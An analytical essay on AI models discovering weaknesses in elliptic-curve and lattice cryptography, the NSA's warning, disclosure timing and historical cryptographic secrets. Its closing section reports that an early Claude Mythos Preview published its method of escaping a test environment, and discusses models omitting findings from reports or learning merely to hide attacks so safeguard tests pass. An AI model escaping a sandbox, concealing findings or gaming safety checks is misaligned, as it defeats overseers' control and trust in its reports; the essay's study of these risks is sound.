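Most organisations will take much longer. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that large British organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. Some equipment can't be updated. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the hardware checks that confirm a device's software is genuine, which owners may be able to change only by replacing the device.

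Delay also does harm that later repairs can't undo. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca shows who should worry. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until its owner replaces the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. The owner is in trouble if

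*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, a record that must stay private for 20 years is safe only if attackers can't break the old encryption for at least 24 years. For a password that its owner changes every month, the old encryption has to hold for only a little over four years. A forger has to produce a digital signature while people still accept the old signing method, so an owner who replaces that method in time loses nothing. "No immediate threat" is therefore much better news for someone signing software than for the hospital.

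### How soon somebody else will find them

The companies made their discoveries separately and within "recent months". That is a worrying sign, but a weaker one than it looks, because they don't say in their statement whether they found the same weakness. They also use similar methods and hire similar people, so their two successes are weaker evidence than they would be if the companies had nothing in common.

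The table gives the chance that another party finds a weakness by each date, counting from December 2026 and assuming a constant rate. The lowest rate is RAND's older figure for software flaws, and the other two are guesses.

| Rediscovery rate, per year | By mid-2027, when the two companies finish | By the end of 2030, the US federal deadline | By the end of 2035, the British date |
|---|---|---|---|
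| 0.06 | 3% | 21% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 86% | 99% |
| 1 | 44% | 98% | over 99% |

At either of the higher rates, secrecy will probably protect organisations that move as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI, but probably not those that take until the official deadlines. It took four months for a freely available Chinese model to come close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. If the lag in mathematics is similar, others may have the necessary ability by the spring of 2027, though they would still have to apply it to the right problem. The lag could be longer, because finding a new attack on a well-studied problem is quite unlike exploiting a browser.

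The time between the two discoveries would be the best public evidence on the rate, but the companies are keeping that secret too. They have a fair reason, because a rival could infer from the dates roughly which generation of model was good enough. As a result, though, nobody outside the companies can check the rate, and the case for secrecy depends on it more than on any other number.

### What the announcement gave away

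An attacker learns from the official statements alone that there is an undiscovered weakness in the mathematics of cryptography people use today, and that an AI model can find it. That may be enough to make a rival laboratory start looking.

An unnamed source told NBC News that the research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two widely used forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, P-256 and Curve25519, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reached a similar view from the NSA's technical guidance, which allowed larger versions of older methods as a stopgap but not these curves. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

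None of this is confirmed. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that Valsorda was interpreting indirect wording. Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* points out that the guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken, and that the methods it tells operators to remove aren't approved for those systems anyway. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other common method, were affected. He was either hinting at what had been found or naming both methods to avoid giving a hint.

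If the guess about the curves is right, within a week the public had worked out roughly where the weakness was, even though the people keeping it secret had named no algorithm. Much of the information came from advice that defenders needed. An agency can't tell people which methods to stop using first without hinting at which are weakest.

The government could have said less by repeating its usual warning about quantum computers and leaving out the AI discoveries. But organisations had heard that warning for years and were still planning to finish migrating in the 2030s. A new warning needed a new reason, and the new reason was the AI discoveries themselves, which the government would otherwise have kept secret. The agencies accepted a real attention hazard to speed up the migration, and this was probably the right decision given how long the migration takes.

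The vagueness of the companies' warning also did harm. It didn't tell bitcoin owners, who prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, whether they were at risk. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin fell from nearly $59,600 on the day before the warning to about $43,200 on 5 December, though other things move that price too. Each operator of an encrypted system has to guess whether to adopt the companies' 2027 date.

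### Who decided, and what outsiders can't judge

The two companies and the US government decided what to release. Cloudflare and the British agency learned something beforehand or soon after. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention consulting any independent cryptographer, hospital, bank or foreign government about these weaknesses.

The NSA has mixed interests in such a secret, since it also reads other countries' messages. Its public advice is some evidence that it didn't want to save the weakness for itself, because anyone who follows the advice also stops the NSA from exploiting it. But foreign systems that migrate slowly will stay vulnerable in the meantime, and nobody outside the agency knows whether that affected the timing.

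Someone relying only on public statements can't tell:

- which methods are affected, and how much easier the attack makes it to break them;
- whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, an enormous ordinary one or a rented server;
- whether the two companies found one weakness or two;
- how long the government knew before 2 December;
- whether anyone without a stake in the answer has checked the work.

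An outsider can therefore reasonably agree that the companies should withhold the method, but can't tell whether the warning came at the right time. If the companies had known about the weaknesses for two weeks, they acted fast, but if they had known for five months, the delay left everyone who sent a sensitive message during the summer worse off.

The companies could answer some of these questions without helping an attacker. They could let an independent cryptographer read the full findings and report on whether the public assessment was fair, as SecureBio did with Anthropic's risk report. They could also publish a hash of a dated record now and release the record later. They didn't say in their statement what would end the secrecy. It would have been enough to say, "When another group publishes, or at the end of 2030, an outside panel will decide what to release."

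### Why Anthropic published the lattice papers

Anthropic handled another set of results very differently. On 30 November it published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, which protects messages using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had also found these results. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, so the papers concern the methods that are replacing older cryptography.

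One paper describes an attack by quantum computer that is *asymptotically* faster than earlier ones on some of these problems, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Such an attack can be a real advance and still be useless. As an invented example, suppose that for a problem of size *n*, the old attack takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 1,024, the old attack needs about 2^307 steps and the new one 2^1000, so an attacker would stay with the old one. The new attack is faster only when *n* is above about 6,900.

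Three researchers who reviewed the real attack told NPR that it would need a machine with many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the attack to systems in use. It also found nothing that an ordinary computer could use against the main lattice systems.

Weighing what attackers could do with the details against what defenders need from them can justify publishing one result and withholding the other. Attackers could do nothing with the lattice paper, while the people who choose standards needed the mathematics. The attack works on "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them fast. Anthropic said it now had less long-term confidence in these, and that the other three papers gave it more confidence in unstructured ones. A standards body needs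 more than a warning to work out which designs share the weakness, and it needs to know before the world has finished moving to them. With the older cryptography, attackers may be able to use the method, and defenders need only the warning.

The strongest reason for doubt is that publication invites others to improve the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who assessed the papers, expects improvements soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group says it is not yet known whether such improvements could ever make breaking the actual standards feasible. If they could, it would be far better to find out now than in 2035. An attacker would also need a large quantum computer, so defenders should have some time to react.

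The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older methods. It also suggested combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that let an operator quickly replace one of the schemes.

#### Two weeks of rumour

The papers were harmless in practice, but their release did not go smoothly. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. On 26 November *Nature* published an article about a rumoured breakthrough, and by the weekend people feared that AI had broken RSA.

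On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title. He hadn't added random characters to the title before hashing it, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title from the hash.

*'A complete nothingburger'* (The Block, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought results like these had never needed a period of secrecy. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on the people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers.

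Kobeissi's complaint is reasonable, because a two-line notice on 26 November saying that the coming papers threatened nothing in use would have given attackers very little. But Anthropic probably already had the other discovery by then. It couldn't honestly have said that it knew of no weakness in current cryptography, and reassuring people about only the lattice papers might have led them to ask what else it knew. If a company always reassures the public about harmless results, its silence suggests that it has found something dangerous. It can make its silence less revealing by announcing the same fixed review period for every cryptographic result, dangerous or not.

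Releasing the harmless result two days before the serious warning also caused confusion. *Infosecurity Magazine* presented the lattice research as one of the NSA's reasons for the warning, although a US official had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it concerned a different discovery.

### Two companies and one government

To defend their testing, the companies cite a *Fortune* article by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. They say she argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They add that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT made the same point to NPR about the lattice papers, and he wants people with the best AI models to keep trying.

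That is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show what to do after finding one. Failed attacks build trust in a system only if people hear about them. And if adversaries will find the same weaknesses anyway, secrecy is worth less, so Goldwasser's point supports a short period of secrecy better than a long one.

The Rupture Brief raises the concern that two AI companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails. They can repair their own systems first, and they can shape everyone else's view of the danger because no one else can check their claims. Competition between the two companies offers a little protection, since each could expose a misleading account by the other, but on 5 December they published a joint account.

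The review group's more practical request is that AI companies share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are usually safe to publish, and they would help defenders choose which systems to use. But publishing them can still reveal a secret. If a company reports on nine of ten common methods, readers will know to look for a weakness in the tenth. The companies could avoid this by reporting only on methods that people are still considering for future use.

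### Earlier secrets in cryptography

Governments and companies have kept cryptographic discoveries secret before, and some of those secrets are now old enough to judge.

In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the idea behind public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea independently in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman developed their system, essentially the same as Cocks's, in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in 1997, shortly after Ellis died. The agency had apparently made little use of the discovery. The public gained nothing from it until outsiders made the same discovery, and the British researchers went without credit for more than 20 years.

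By 1974 the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which soon became the American government's standard cipher, had discovered *differential cryptanalysis*. This method breaks a cipher by studying how small changes in a message alter the coded result. IBM strengthened DES against it but, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why the team had kept quiet.

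This secret protected DES users from an attack they had never heard of. The NSA presumably gained as well, wherever other designers' ciphers were vulnerable to the attack. The secrecy harmed those designers and their customers. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable. IBM's refusal to explain its design also led many people to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES, although the unexplained parts had made it stronger.

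| Discovery | Holders knew by | Outsiders published | Lead | Who gained from the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Hardly anyone |
| A practical public-key system | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Hardly anyone |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | DES users, and presumably the NSA |

In all three rows, the holders lost their lead when somebody else made the discovery. They never decided it was time to publish, and they stayed quiet for years even after the knowledge was out. That is a strong argument for an expiry condition. The leads were also long because few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s, so nobody should expect a 16-year lead on a secret that two companies reached within months.

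In one respect, Anthropic and OpenAI did better in 2026 than GCHQ and IBM had, because they let the world know that it should replace vulnerable cryptography. GCHQ and IBM had given no hint that they knew anything.

American cryptographers have also tried asking the government before publishing. After several clashes with the NSA in the late 1970s, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Authors could ignore its advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary. The scheme avoided a fight over censorship, but a 1989 case showed its limits. Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox complied, partly because it was a large government contractor. But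 a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The 2026 consultation was voluntary, like that scheme, as far as outsiders can tell. But this time the companies brought the government an attack on systems in use, about which officials had a real warning to give. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the government's goodwill, as Xerox did, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a university's would be.

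### When a model makes the discovery

In both of Anthropic's cases, an AI model was the first to produce the dangerous result. Until now, the holders of dangerous knowledge have been people who could talk, vote and keep a promise. A model that finds a weakness during a test may have a network connection, a file system and instructions written without such a discovery in mind.

The model could report the finding, leave it out of its report, or delete it. Leaving it out is riskier than it might look, because Anthropic and OpenAI test their models before release to learn what they can do. A company that never hears of the finding may release the model to everyone, and the next user may get the answer. Deleting the finding also destroys evidence that defenders would need. Reporting is usually best, provided the report goes somewhere safe. If the model writes the method into an ordinary log, every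 employee who can read the log can learn it.

A model might also publish what it finds, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did with its method of escaping a test environment. Even if this is rare, the risk grows when a company runs the same test many times. If a model publishes a finding in one run out of 1,000, and 1,000 runs reach that finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse with copies of one model in place of colleagues. The copies can't dissuade one another from publishing, but the company can cut their network access before the first run.

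Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards need careful design, because a model that learns to avoid such attacks altogether would be less useful for finding weaknesses before an adversary does. A model that learns only not to disclose such attacks would pass a test of the safeguards while the danger remained. Each company's own testers need a version that still looks for weaknesses and reports what it finds to a named person over a channel few others can read.
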